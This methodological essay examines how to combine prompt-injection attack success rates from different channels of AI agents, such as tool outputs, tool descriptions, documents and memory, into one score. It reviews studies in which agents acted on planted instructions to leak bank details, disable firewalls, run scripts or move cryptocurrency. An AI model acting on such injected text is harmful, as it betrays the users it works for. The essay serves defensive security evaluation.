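# Combining prompt-injection results from several channels into one claim about a model

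## Injection channels, attack success rates and the aggregation problem

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions it can call to search an inbox, open a file, query a database or send a payment. A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from at each step). This cycle repeats until the model returns an answer.

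The user's request and the body of a stranger's email enter the model's context together. The software can label each piece of text by its source, but nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the request as an order and the email as data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the conversation exploits this by planting an instruction in something the agent will read later, and the model may carry it out as though the user had asked. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to work through a checklist of vendors. A hidden comment in the file contains an instruction to email the vendors' bank details to an outside address, but the user sees only a completed checklist.

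Evaluators publish the percentage of prompt-injection attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. This rate depends on the channel through which the attacker's text reaches the model, so one model can have several rates. Anyone choosing between two models would like a single rate for each. The aggregation problem is how to combine a model's several rates into one.

### The model and the harness

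The harness is the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and stores its memory. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) formally separates the model from the harness. It defines the model as a function Π from token sequences to actions, where an action is either a reply or a tool call. A second function, Γ, turns the agent's current context into the token sequence that Π receives. The tools, the outside environment and the gate that can block a proposed call each have their own symbol.

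The model, Π, is only one part of the system that an attack targets. In the OpenClaw agent deployment that Zhao and colleagues examined, the harness labelled a message from any member of a group chat as user text, the same label it gave to the owner's requests. It labelled tool outputs as tool results. A stranger's message in the group therefore looked to the model like a request from the owner, and using a better model would not have changed the label.

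### Four channels

An injection channel, called a "surface" in some papers, is a route by which text written by an attacker enters an agent's context. Four channels matter most here, and they differ in who can write to them.

Tool outputs are whatever a tool returns, such as an email, a product review or the memo line of a bank transfer. Outsiders can often write to them. In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 330 tools by hand and found 17 whose responses include content that an attacker could alter. Even within a single response, access is partial. In their example of a doctor's review, the attacker controls the review text but not the name and rating fields. Access is also harder to get for some tools than for others. Anyone can post a review on Amazon, but usually only a handful of people can edit a shared note in Evernote.

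A tool description documents what a tool does and which arguments it takes. The harness shows it to the model before the model picks a tool. Whoever publishes or maintains the tool writes the description, so the plausible attacker is a malicious publisher or someone who has broken into an honest publisher's systems. Someone who can only send the user an email cannot normally edit the description.

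Retrieved documents are files, web pages and repository contents that the agent fetches as reference material. On the public web, anybody can write them. Inside an organisation, the writer is more likely to be a colleague. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) assume an insider or collaborator with legitimate write access to a shared workspace, which holds between 115 and 328 files per task in their tests. Documents usually arrive through a tool call, so the line between this channel and tool outputs is a convention, and evaluators draw it differently. Zhao and colleagues count WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack as three of their seven surfaces but combine them in one row of results. Such choices cause no problems as long as each row's rate is read separately.

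Memory is text that the harness stores in one session and returns to the context in a later one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets there:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant;
- the summary that an agent writes when its context fills up or a session ends;
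- the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Their attacker cannot read or edit the memory store and can reach it only through the web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent processes. *MemPoison* (2026) adds user input and messages from other agents to these entry points. Injections therefore usually reach memory through another channel, and memory prolongs their effect. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates where the user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference may leak every invoice from then on.

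Every evaluation makes an access assumption about which channels its attacker can write to, and two tests of the same channel can differ on it. In one scenario in Wang's *Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026), the test software loads the attacker's text directly into the memory store before the session begins. This assumes that the attacker either has write access to the store or has already succeeded with an earlier injection. Dash and colleagues rule out write access, so their attack must get the text into memory through an injection.

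### Scenarios, payloads and the attack success rate

The payload is the attacker's text placed in a channel. A scenario is one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, on which the evaluator tries an attack. For a model m, a channel c and a scenario i, let y(m,c,i) equal 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean over the N scenarios tried on that channel:

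p(m,c) = [y(m,c,1) + y(m,c,2) + … + y(m,c,N)] / N

A model's channel profile is the list of its attack success rates, one for each channel. Strictly, m stands for a model inside a particular harness, so two models should be compared in the same harness.

Two benchmarks from 2024 made it customary to publish one attack success rate per model. InjecAgent (Zhan and colleagues) pairs each of 17 user requests with every one of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 scenarios. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs user tasks with attacker goals within each of four simulated environments. It had 240 scenarios for the office workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking, or 629 in all. By 2026 AgentDojo offered more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so two papers that both quote an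 AgentDojo rate may have used different numbers of scenarios.

Both teams put their payloads in content that tools return. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such evaluations for treating an attack success rate measured on one channel as a property of the model.

An evaluation also needs a rule for when an attack counts as a success (y = 1). Debenedetti and colleagues wrote code that inspects the environment after each run, for instance to check whether the forbidden email was sent. Looser rules can greatly inflate the success rate. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs under two definitions. Counting a success whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool gave a rate of 21.7%, while also checking the call's arguments gave 1.2%. The rates differed because the user's own task often needed the same tool.

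Half-completed attacks are another source of disagreement. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judging procedures scored the same 14,560 runs and found similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%. When partial compliance also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%. If an evaluator takes the rates for two channels from different papers, the difference between them may reflect the success criteria rather than the channels.

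### Reading the payload and acting on it

An attack can fail because the payload never enters the context, or because it enters and the model does not act on it. Wang argues that a single outcome rate conflates the two. Let r(m,c) be the share of scenarios in which the model reads the payload, in the sense that the payload enters its context. Let a(m,c) be the share of those scenarios in which the attack then succeeds. A payload that the model never reads cannot cause anything, so

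p(m,c) = r(m,c) × a(m,c)

*APEX-Harm* (Yang et al.) reports both the attack success rate and the exposure rate, r. In one of its attack types, a background program plants the payload while the agent is working. With 30 scenarios per model, this attack succeeded 5 times (17%) against each of Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gemini 3.7 Flash read the payload in 26 scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 15, so the attack succeeded in 19% of the scenarios where Gemini 3.7 Flash read the payload and 33% of those where GPT-5.6 Sol did.

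Zeros hide even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both scored 0% on this attack, the former after reading 27 payloads and the latter after reading 5. Nobody should draw much comfort from 0 out of 5. (Each scenario ran only once, so none of these figures is precise.)

The factor r depends heavily on the task and on where the attacker places the injection, and much less on how inclined the model is to resist. In a separate test on 20 scenarios, the same team gave the attacker three or four keywords from the user's request, enough to give the planted file a plausible name. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, exposure rose from 80% to 95% and the attack success rate rose from 60% to 75%. The attack success rate divided by exposure, a(m,c), rose only from 75% to 79%, so most of the attacker's gain came from getting the file opened.

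The share of scenarios in which the model reads the payload, r, affects comparisons between channels because it depends on where the payload is placed. AgentDojo puts the documentation of every available tool in the prompt, so a payload in a tool description has r = 1 unless a defence withholds that description. The model reads a payload in a tool output only if it calls the tool. Suppose a model acts on 40% of the payloads it reads, whatever their source, and calls the poisoned tool in half the scenarios. The attack success rate is then 40% for tool descriptions and 20% for tool outputs, even though the model treats both kinds of text the same way.

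An evaluator who drops the runs without a tool call would report 40% for both. That figure describes how the model behaves when it encounters a payload, while the 20% describes how often a planted payload succeeds. A drawback of dropping runs is that the remaining scenarios may differ between models or channels.

Published studies make this choice differently. Zhan and colleagues start each InjecAgent case after the agent has called the tool and received the payload, which fixes r at 1. Their main figure (ASR-valid, as opposed to ASR-all) also excludes malformed outputs, so it is close to a(m,c) alone. Debenedetti and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools but put payloads where a correct solution of the task would look, which keeps r high without fixing it. Sakib and colleagues place an identical payload either in a tool's output or in its description and divide by all episodes in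 both conditions, so the gap they measure includes any difference in how often a model calls the tool.

An attack through memory takes more steps, since the harness must store the payload and later retrieve it before the model can act on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues measure storage and retrieval separately. After the poisoned session, a judge model checks whether the memory store holds the payload whole, reworded or in fragments. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the harness retrieves any part of the payload.

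For the final step, they report both the share of runs in which at least one later session achieves the attacker's goal and the share of all later sessions that do. A single run with ten later sessions and one success gives 100% on the first measure and 10% on the second. A channel profile could list either number as the success rate for memory.

Sometimes r is close to zero and the evaluator does not know it. The benchmark that Shaw audited failed to deliver 39 of its 43 payloads but still counted every one as a trial. One model had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%, which Shaw attributes largely to the missing payloads and to scoring by tool name. Under the corrected harness, the same model read the payload in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none of them.

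### Two models, two channels, two answers

In an invented example, an evaluator tests two models in one harness, with the same 100 scenarios and the same success criterion on each of two channels.

| | Tool output | Tool description | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 2% | 30% | 16% | 30% |

B is the safer model if we compare average attack success rates, but A is safer if we compare the maximums. We wouldn't need a rule for combining the channels if one model had lower rates on both, but B is better on one and worse on the other, and testing more scenarios would only confirm this. B's results are plausible, since Sakib and colleagues found wider gaps between the same two channels.

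The choice is even harder because a model can act only on the payloads it reads. Suppose B called the poisoned tool in only 10 of the 100 scenarios. Its 2% attack success rate would then mean that it acted on 2 of the 10 payloads it read. If an attacker found a way to make B call the tool every time, and B still acted on a fifth of the payloads, that rate would rise to 20%. B's average would rise from 16% to 25%, and A would be the safer model by either measure.

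## How much vulnerability changes from one channel to another

In the invented example, Model B's attack success rate was 28 points higher through tool descriptions than through tool outputs. Real gaps can be more than twice that size, though for most models they are smaller. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that test the same payload in different channels and change nothing else. If an evaluator uses a different attack in each channel, the gap may come from the attacks rather than the channels.

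### One payload in two places

Sakib and colleagues ran such an experiment on 13 models from six providers, using AgentDojo's four environments. They gave the agent an attacker-controlled tool. They appended the same payload, byte for byte, to the text the tool returns in one condition and to the tool's description in the other. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the success check stayed the same. Each scenario therefore gives a pair of results, for a total of 3,415 pairs, or 6,830 attack attempts.

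Whether tool outputs or tool descriptions are the more vulnerable channel depends on the model. The two largest gaps ran in opposite directions. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. The averages over all 13 models were much closer, at 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions. Across the 52 combinations of model and environment, outputs were more vulnerable in 31, descriptions were more vulnerable in 18, and three were ties.

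These gaps change which models look safer. Sakib and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that the model with the lower rate differed between outputs and descriptions for 35 of the 78 pairs, or 44.9% (95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so an evaluator could infer very little about a model's rank on descriptions from its rank on outputs. Within single environments, the share of pairs that differed ranged from 38.5% in travel to 57.7% in workspace.

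The count gives every reversal the same weight, however small the difference behind it. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B were only 0.2 points apart on outputs, and their reversal counts as much as the one between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1. Gemini-3-Flash alone is involved in 11 of the 35 reversals. If we drop it and GPT-5.4, the published rates give 19 reversals among the remaining 55 pairs, or 35%, lower but still a lot. Some pairs also compare rates from different sets of tasks, because eight of the models faced 175 scenarios each and the other five faced 403.

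### The effect of the channel depends on the model

Sakib and colleagues tested this dependence with two logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds that an attack succeeds. The first adds up separate effects:

log-odds of success = model + channel + environment + attacker's goal

The second statistical model adds a term for each combination of AI model and channel. If descriptions were harder to attack than outputs by the same amount for every AI model, these extra terms would improve the fit no more than chance would. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, was 1036.4 with 12 degrees of freedom, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 21 only one time in twenty. The calculation treats all attempts as independent, but the same scenarios recur across channels and AI models, so the published p-value (about 10⁻²¹⁴) is too extreme to take literally. Even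 so, no plausible correction would make the simpler statistical model adequate.

The effect of the channel depends on the model (a statistical interaction), so no single factor can convert an output rate into a description rate. The factor would have to be above 1 for Gemini-3-Flash and far below 1 for GPT-4.1.

Models also differed in which attacker's goals they carried out, and in the same data, results varied more across combinations of model and attacker's goal than across combinations of model and channel. An evaluator who tests every channel with one kind of attack may still miss most of what distinguishes two models. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) list nine properties on which injections differ, such as whether the attack waits for a condition and whether it fits the topic of the user's request. Of all the pairings of categories from two different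 properties, 13% appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they checked.

Part of the gap between channels may come from exposure, because a model that never calls a tool won't read a payload in its output but will still read one in its description. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of a successful attack fell roughly threefold for each turn the payload was delayed, mostly because the agent had finished its task before reaching it. Low exposure could therefore explain some of the gap in GPT-5.4's attack success rates, which were 0.0% for tool outputs and 29.4% for tool descriptions.

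Differences in exposure cannot explain GPT-4.1's results, however. That model had the payload in its context in every description scenario, yet acted on it far less often than when the payload came from a tool output. Differences in exposure can only make descriptions look more vulnerable, so wherever outputs were the more vulnerable channel, the cause has to be how the model responded to the text.

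Even then, the same text may not be the same request in both channels. The payload claimed that using the tool required an extra step. A model that reads this in the tool's description can ignore it if it doesn't plan to use the tool, but a model that reads it in the tool's output has already called the tool.

Models' internal activations also provide some evidence of differences between channels. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. At the deepest layer they tested in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained and tested on the same channel was right at least 91% of the time. When they trained it on user messages and tested it on tool descriptions, or the reverse, accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. *Readable Before Actionable*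 (2026) reports a similar failure in a small Qwen model, where interventions on the activations carried over poorly between tool outputs and memory. Neither result explains why one model is weaker on tool outputs and another on tool descriptions, and Syed and Yasaei did not probe tool outputs.

### What a test of tool outputs alone would miss

Although the rankings reverse, testing only outputs would have missed little for most models. For each model and environment, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two rates and subtracted the output rate. The difference is how far an output-only test would have understated the rate in the worse channel. It averaged 9.1 points, but the median model's figure was 1.4 points, and for five of the 13 models it was zero. Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for most of the average, which falls to 2.1 points without them.

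For most of these models, testing tool outputs alone would have been nearly good enough. The two exceptions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, looked safest on tool outputs and were the only models to score below 10% there. If we rank the models by their worse channel instead, GPT-5.4 drops only from first to second, while Gemini-3-Flash drops from second to last. The two rankings disagree on 15 of the 78 pairs of models.

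### Predicting the weaker channel

An evaluator who cannot test every channel in every setting has to choose which one to test. Sakib and colleagues checked whether earlier results help with that choice. For each model, they set one environment aside, found which channel had the higher average rate in the other three, and used that channel to attack the model in the one set aside.

The rule picked the weaker channel in 76.9% of the 52 cases, compared with 60% for always picking the tool output (31 cases, plus three ties). The rule was right in all four environments for seven of the models. It was wrong in all four for Qwen3-32B, because that model was weaker on outputs in two environments and on descriptions in the other two.

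Attacks on the chosen channel succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for outputs alone and 46.5% for an evaluator who always knew which channel was weaker. The gain over outputs alone was 6.6 points, but its 95% interval includes zero (−1.5 to 18.2), so I would treat the rule as promising but unproven. The interval is wide because the four results for each model are related, which leaves only 13 independent units.

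Results from other companies' models did not help in choosing the channel. When Sakib and colleagues chose it without results from the target model's provider, the success rate fell to 30.5%, worse than testing outputs every time. Trying five scenarios on both channels and keeping the more vulnerable one gave 44.1%, about as good as having full results from three other environments.

### Defences that work on one channel

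A defence can also look better or worse depending on the channel. Sakib and colleagues tried three of AgentDojo's defences with three models in the banking environment. One repeats the user's request after the tool output, another (spotlighting) puts delimiters around tool outputs to mark them as data, and the third (the tool filter) withholds the specifications of some tools from the model. Utility here is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

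| | Tool output | Tool description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut the attack success rate on tool outputs by two fifths but did not lower it on tool descriptions. An evaluator who tested only outputs would have recommended this defense, even though the agent still followed more than half of the attacks in tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues say spotlighting also substantially reduced success on outputs, but in their results it lowered the rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

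The tool filter stopped every attack on both channels by lowering exposure. Once it removes the attacker's tool, the model cannot read the tool's description or call it. But the filter also removes tools that the user's task needs. The share of tasks completed (utility) fell from 64.6% to 27.1%, so the agent is safe partly because it does less.

### The same models with other payloads

Sakib and colleagues' main results all come from two channels and one payload template, with only the attacker's goal changing between scenarios. They also tested variants of the template on a few models that were vulnerable to injections through descriptions. The full template succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing one component at a time raised the rate, to as much as 58.3%, while the bare instruction succeeded only 21.7% of the time. They did not test these variants through tool outputs, so the experiment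 cannot show whether the gap between channels would remain if the wording changed.

Syed and Yasaei tested ten open-weight models and concluded that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data. For the five models whose makers advertise them for agent use, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time through descriptions and 6.7% through outputs. For the other five, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Attacks succeeded more often through descriptions than through outputs in every model except Gemma 3 27B.

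Three of the models appear in both studies, and for all three the direction of the gap is different:

| | Sakib: output | Sakib: description | Syed: output | Syed: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42% | 31% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 5% | 33% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51% | 46% | 1% | 53% |

The most likely reason is that Syed and Yasaei used different payloads in these two channels, although they describe them as "the same payload". In their 50 cases for tool descriptions, the payload gets the model to call a different, legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. They wrote a separate set of 24 cases for tool outputs, with different tasks and wording. Their comparison therefore mixes the effect of the channel with the effect of the attack.

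Where they did keep the text identical, they compared a tool description with the user's own message and made the same tools available in both conditions. GPT-OSS 120B carried out the instruction 64% of the time from the tool description and 39% from the user's message. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 16% and 83%. These results reproduce the interaction between model and location with other models and other attacks, but they don't compare two injection channels, because an indirect attacker cannot write the user's message.

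Sakib and colleagues found that one model's weaker channel changed when they repeated their experiment outside AgentDojo, using four simple scenarios, four models and 160 runs. Gemini-3-Flash was again weaker on descriptions and GPT-4.1 on outputs. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been much weaker on outputs, was now weaker on descriptions, where 75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25% on outputs.

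Wording can reverse a comparison between models even within one channel. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) measured how often a model saved a planted instruction to memory, with 40 runs for each combination. GPT-4o saved it in 0% of runs when the payload looked like a compliance memo and in 100% when it looked like a technical specification. GPT-5.1 saved it in 47.5% of runs with the memo and 0% with the specification. A test that used only the memo would have made GPT-4o look safer.

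We can be confident that a model's vulnerability differs between channels and that the pattern varies from model to model. Which channel is weaker for a particular model is much less certain, because for at least some models the answer changes with the attack. The held-out test does not show which is weaker across attacks, since it used the same payload template in all four environments.

### Memory and retrieved documents

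No published experiment compares memory with documents the way Sakib and colleagues compared tool outputs with tool descriptions. The nearest is Wang's study from March 2026, with 950 runs on five models. Its most striking result was that DeepSeek Chat followed the injection in 0 of 24 runs when the payload was in memory and in 8 of 8 runs when a web page or database query returned it. An evaluator who tested only one of those channels would have reported an attack success rate of either 0% or 100%.

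Each of the other four models followed injections at the same rate in both channels. GPT-4o-mini followed all of them (12 of 12 and 8 of 8), and GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed none.

Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live tool responses. I doubt this because of another test in the study, in which one agent summarised a poisoned web page into memory and a second agent read the summary. With DeepSeek in both roles, the attack succeeded in 8 of 8 runs, so the model did act on an injection it had read from memory. The memory results may differ because of the task or the form of the record. Wang did not match the tasks across channels and does not state that the payload's wording was the same. The 24 memory runs also repeat a single task at temperature zero (the setting that makes a model's output least random), so they provide little evidence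 about other tasks.

There is even less evidence for PDF documents, because Wang ran each combination only three times. DeepSeek followed the injection in all three runs with visible text and all three with white text. GPT-4o-mini followed it in none of the visible-text runs and one of the white-text runs. The injection also had to pass through a first agent's summary before a second agent could act on it, so GPT-4o-mini's low numbers may reflect the summary and not the PDF.

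*GitInject* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of two kinds of document in a code repository. It placed attacks either in a configuration file that the coding agent reads or in the text of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). For each of two attacks, all ten versions succeeded in the configuration file and all ten failed in the pull request. Each attack's ten versions had the same goal but different wording, so a lucky phrase is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the test covered only one model and one workflow, with a single run per version. A coarse list of channels would group both locations as "retrieved documents", and their average attack success rate would be 50%, even though the actual rates were 100% and 0%.

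Vulnerability through memory varies just as much, depending on the memory's design. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested a payload from AgentDojo, where it normally arrives in tool outputs, on agents with several designs of long-term memory. The payload failed almost every time against most designs, but it succeeded in 1% to 22% of cases against MemoryOS and in 92% against ExpeL, which stores records of past task runs.

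The success rate of memory attacks also depends on the model. One *MemoryDojo* experiment kept the payloads fixed for each memory system and changed the model. With the Letta memory system and GLM-5.3-Flash, the harness retrieved the payload in 100% of later tasks, but the attack succeeded in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness retrieved the payload in 72% of tasks, and the attack succeeded in 46%. A "memory" rate in a channel profile therefore describes one model with one memory system, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

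### A large benchmark that mixes its channels

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks that an agent performs through a command line. They collected 41,824 attack trajectories, 26,220 of them without any defence. They planted payloads in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Their software labels everything the agent reads with one of 12 source types, which is the information a channel profile needs.

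Nguyen and colleagues do not publish an attack success rate for each channel. Such rates could not isolate the channel's effect anyway, because they wrote the 56 attacks by hand and placed each one only where it fitted. The benchmark also leaves out tool descriptions and persistent memory. It mainly reports one attack success rate per model, which averages 19.6% when a language model judges the runs. The highest rate was 41.9%, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. The lowest was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they warn against reading that as robustness, because a spending limit cut many of that model's runs short.

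INFUSE does show how much factors other than the channel can change the rate. The average over models was 4.6% on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. If an evaluator tests two channels on different tasks, the results could easily differ by that much even if the channel has no effect.

Vulnerability also depends on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main benchmark in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. They then repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded there, with the same model and task, in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. This drop somewhat exaggerates the harness's effect, because they repeated only successful attacks, some of which would have failed on a second run in Mini-SWE-Agent too. Still, a developer who moves a model to another harness can't assume that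 its channel profile will hold.

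## Averaging over channels

Most evaluators who publish a single number for a model get it by averaging its channel rates, which they can do in two ways.

The case-weighted mean divides all successes by all test cases, so a channel with more cases counts for more. The equal-channel mean is the plain average of the channel rates, so each channel counts once. If channel c has N(c) cases, and there are K channels and N cases in total, then for a model m

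case-weighted mean = [N(1) × p(m,1) + … + N(K) × p(m,K)] / N

equal-channel mean = [p(m,1) + … + p(m,K)] / K

A micro-average pools the cases from all channels, while a macro-average gives each channel equal weight. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of attack detection on datasets from several sources, reports both because the largest sources dominate the micro-average. It treats a large gap between the two as a reason to examine each source separately.

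Both formulas are weighted means of the form w(1) × p(m,1) + … + w(K) × p(m,K), with weights that add up to 1. The case-weighted mean sets w(c) to N(c)/N, and the equal-channel mean sets every weight to 1/K.

A weighted mean is the success rate of an attacker who picks channel c with probability w(c) and then tries a random test case on that channel. The chance of choosing c and succeeding is w(c) × p(m,c), and adding this up over the channels gives the weighted mean. The case-weighted mean corresponds to an attacker who draws a random case from the whole test set, and the equal-channel mean to one who picks each channel with equal probability, so neither attacker takes into account which channel works.

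### Five models on LivePI

LivePI, the May 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, shows how far apart the two means can be. They ran the OpenClaw agent on a real virtual machine, with working test accounts for email and three chat apps, a browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker had five possible goals:

- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider;
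- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates;
- download and run an untrusted script;
- forward a summary of the inbox;
- transfer cryptocurrency.

A test case combines a channel, an attack technique and a goal. Seven channels, twelve techniques and five goals would give 420 cases, but most combinations made no sense, so Zhao and colleagues built 169. On each of the three chat apps, they posted one direct message per goal, for 15 cases in all. For email, local documents and Gist (a site for sharing text and code, here hosting a programming tutorial), they used ten techniques per goal, for 50 cases each. For links to code repositories, they used one technique on four goals, for four cases. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the team also checked for effects such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting.

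| Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15 cases) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Email (50) | 2.0% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Local documents (50) | 0.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Repository links (4) | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gist (50) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
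| Total (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The rows differ in the attack used as well as the channel. Unlike the other attacks, the repository attack doesn't require the model to obey a written instruction. It hides harmful code in a package, and the code runs when the agent imports it.

The total row is the case-weighted mean. Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes in group chats, 1 by email and 2 through repository links, for a total of 18 out of 169, or 10.7%. The equal-channel mean of the same five rows is (100 + 2 + 0 + 50 + 0) / 5 = 30.4%. Counting the three chat apps separately gives seven channels and an equal-channel mean of 352 / 7 = 50.3%.

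| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-weighted mean | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Equal-channel mean, five rows | 30.4% | 43.6% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| Equal-channel mean, seven channels | 50.3% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Worst-channel rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All of these figures for Opus are correct and come from the same 169 runs. They differ because the random attacker posts in a group chat 9% of the time under the case-weighted mean, 20% under five equal rows and 43% under seven equal channels.

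### Case counts as hidden weights

Each channel's weight in the LivePI total follows from the number of techniques that suited it, and nobody chose the 9% that group chat carries. Email, local documents and Gist together supply 150 of the 169 cases, or 89%, because each could take ten different wordings of every goal, while a chat message took one.

Zhao and colleagues chose those ten wordings from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs. If they had kept twenty, with the same success rates, Opus would have scored 19 out of 319, or 6.0%. With one typical wording per goal, there would have been 34 cases and an expected score of about 50%. The case-weighted mean for this model therefore depends heavily on how many wordings the test designer included.

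Adding attacks that always fail has the same effect. Fifty more of them would lower the Opus score from 10.7% to 18 / 219 = 8.2% without any change in the model. Gist already comes close to being a set of such attacks, since four of the five models resisted all 50. Without Gist, Opus would score 15.1%.

Dropping Gist also changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model on which any Gist attacks succeeded, has the highest total in the published table. On the other 119 cases it scores 33.6%, below GPT-5.3-Codex at 38.7% and GLM-5 at 39.5%. The equal-channel mean over the four remaining rows gives the same new order, so using that mean would not have kept the ranking from changing.

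An evaluator can also raise the average, sometimes for good reasons. To test defences on INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues used 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents were most vulnerable, because a test can only show that a defence works where attacks would otherwise succeed. The undefended attack success rate was 58.2% on this subset, compared with 19.6% on the full benchmark. Part of that gap is due to the choice of models, because the subset figure covers five models and the full-benchmark figure covers 19. Nguyen and colleagues warn against extrapolating from the subset, but readers can easily miss that warning when someone quotes the number alone.

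These hidden weights distort comparisons most when they differ between models. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 10% of the time through tool outputs and 50% through tool descriptions, while for model B the rates are 20% and 60%. A is safer on both channels. But if the evaluator ran 20 output cases and 80 description cases on A, and 80 output cases and 20 description cases on B, the case-weighted means are 42% for A and 28% for B. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It can happen in practice because evaluators often run different numbers of cases on different models. In INFUSE, the number of undefended attack runs per model ranged from 94 to 1,977.

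Excluding attacks that the agent never encounters can create the same imbalance, because each defence is then scored on its own mix of cases. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turns benchmarks of agent usefulness into injection tests by planting payloads at points that an agent visited in a normal run. A defended agent may take another route and miss the payload, so the paper reports both a net rate, which divides successes by all attacks, and an effective rate, which excludes attacks that the agent is confirmed never to have reached.

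The two rates can differ widely. On AppWorld, a benchmark for personal assistants, one of the four attacks left after this exclusion succeeded against the model Meta-SecAlign, an effective rate of 25%. The full attack set has at least 48 attacks, so the net rate is at most 2.1%.

When every channel is tested on the same scenarios, the case counts are equal, so averaging over cases gives the same result as averaging over channels. That average can still mislead. Sakib and colleagues tried each scenario on both of their channels, and the average for Gemini-3-Flash is 41.7%, far from its rate on either channel (8.8% and 74.6%). The two channels differed by more than 10 percentage points in 33 of their 52 combinations of model and environment.

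### Trading one channel against another

Any average lets a good result on one channel make up for a bad result on another. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, points out that the weights in a linear average set how much gain on one indicator offsets a given loss on another, although people usually think of them as measures of importance.

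A one-point change in the email attack success rate affects LivePI's total as much as a 12.5-point change in the repository-link rate. Making GPT-5.3-Codex immune to the repository attack would remove four successful attacks and lower its total by 2.4 points. Cutting its email rate from 20% to 12% would lower the total by the same amount, though few security teams would consider the two improvements equally valuable.

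Where such offsetting should be limited, the handbook suggests a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. One could apply it to the share of attacks that a model resists on each channel. This would not help much on LivePI, where all five models would score zero because none resisted any group-chat attack.

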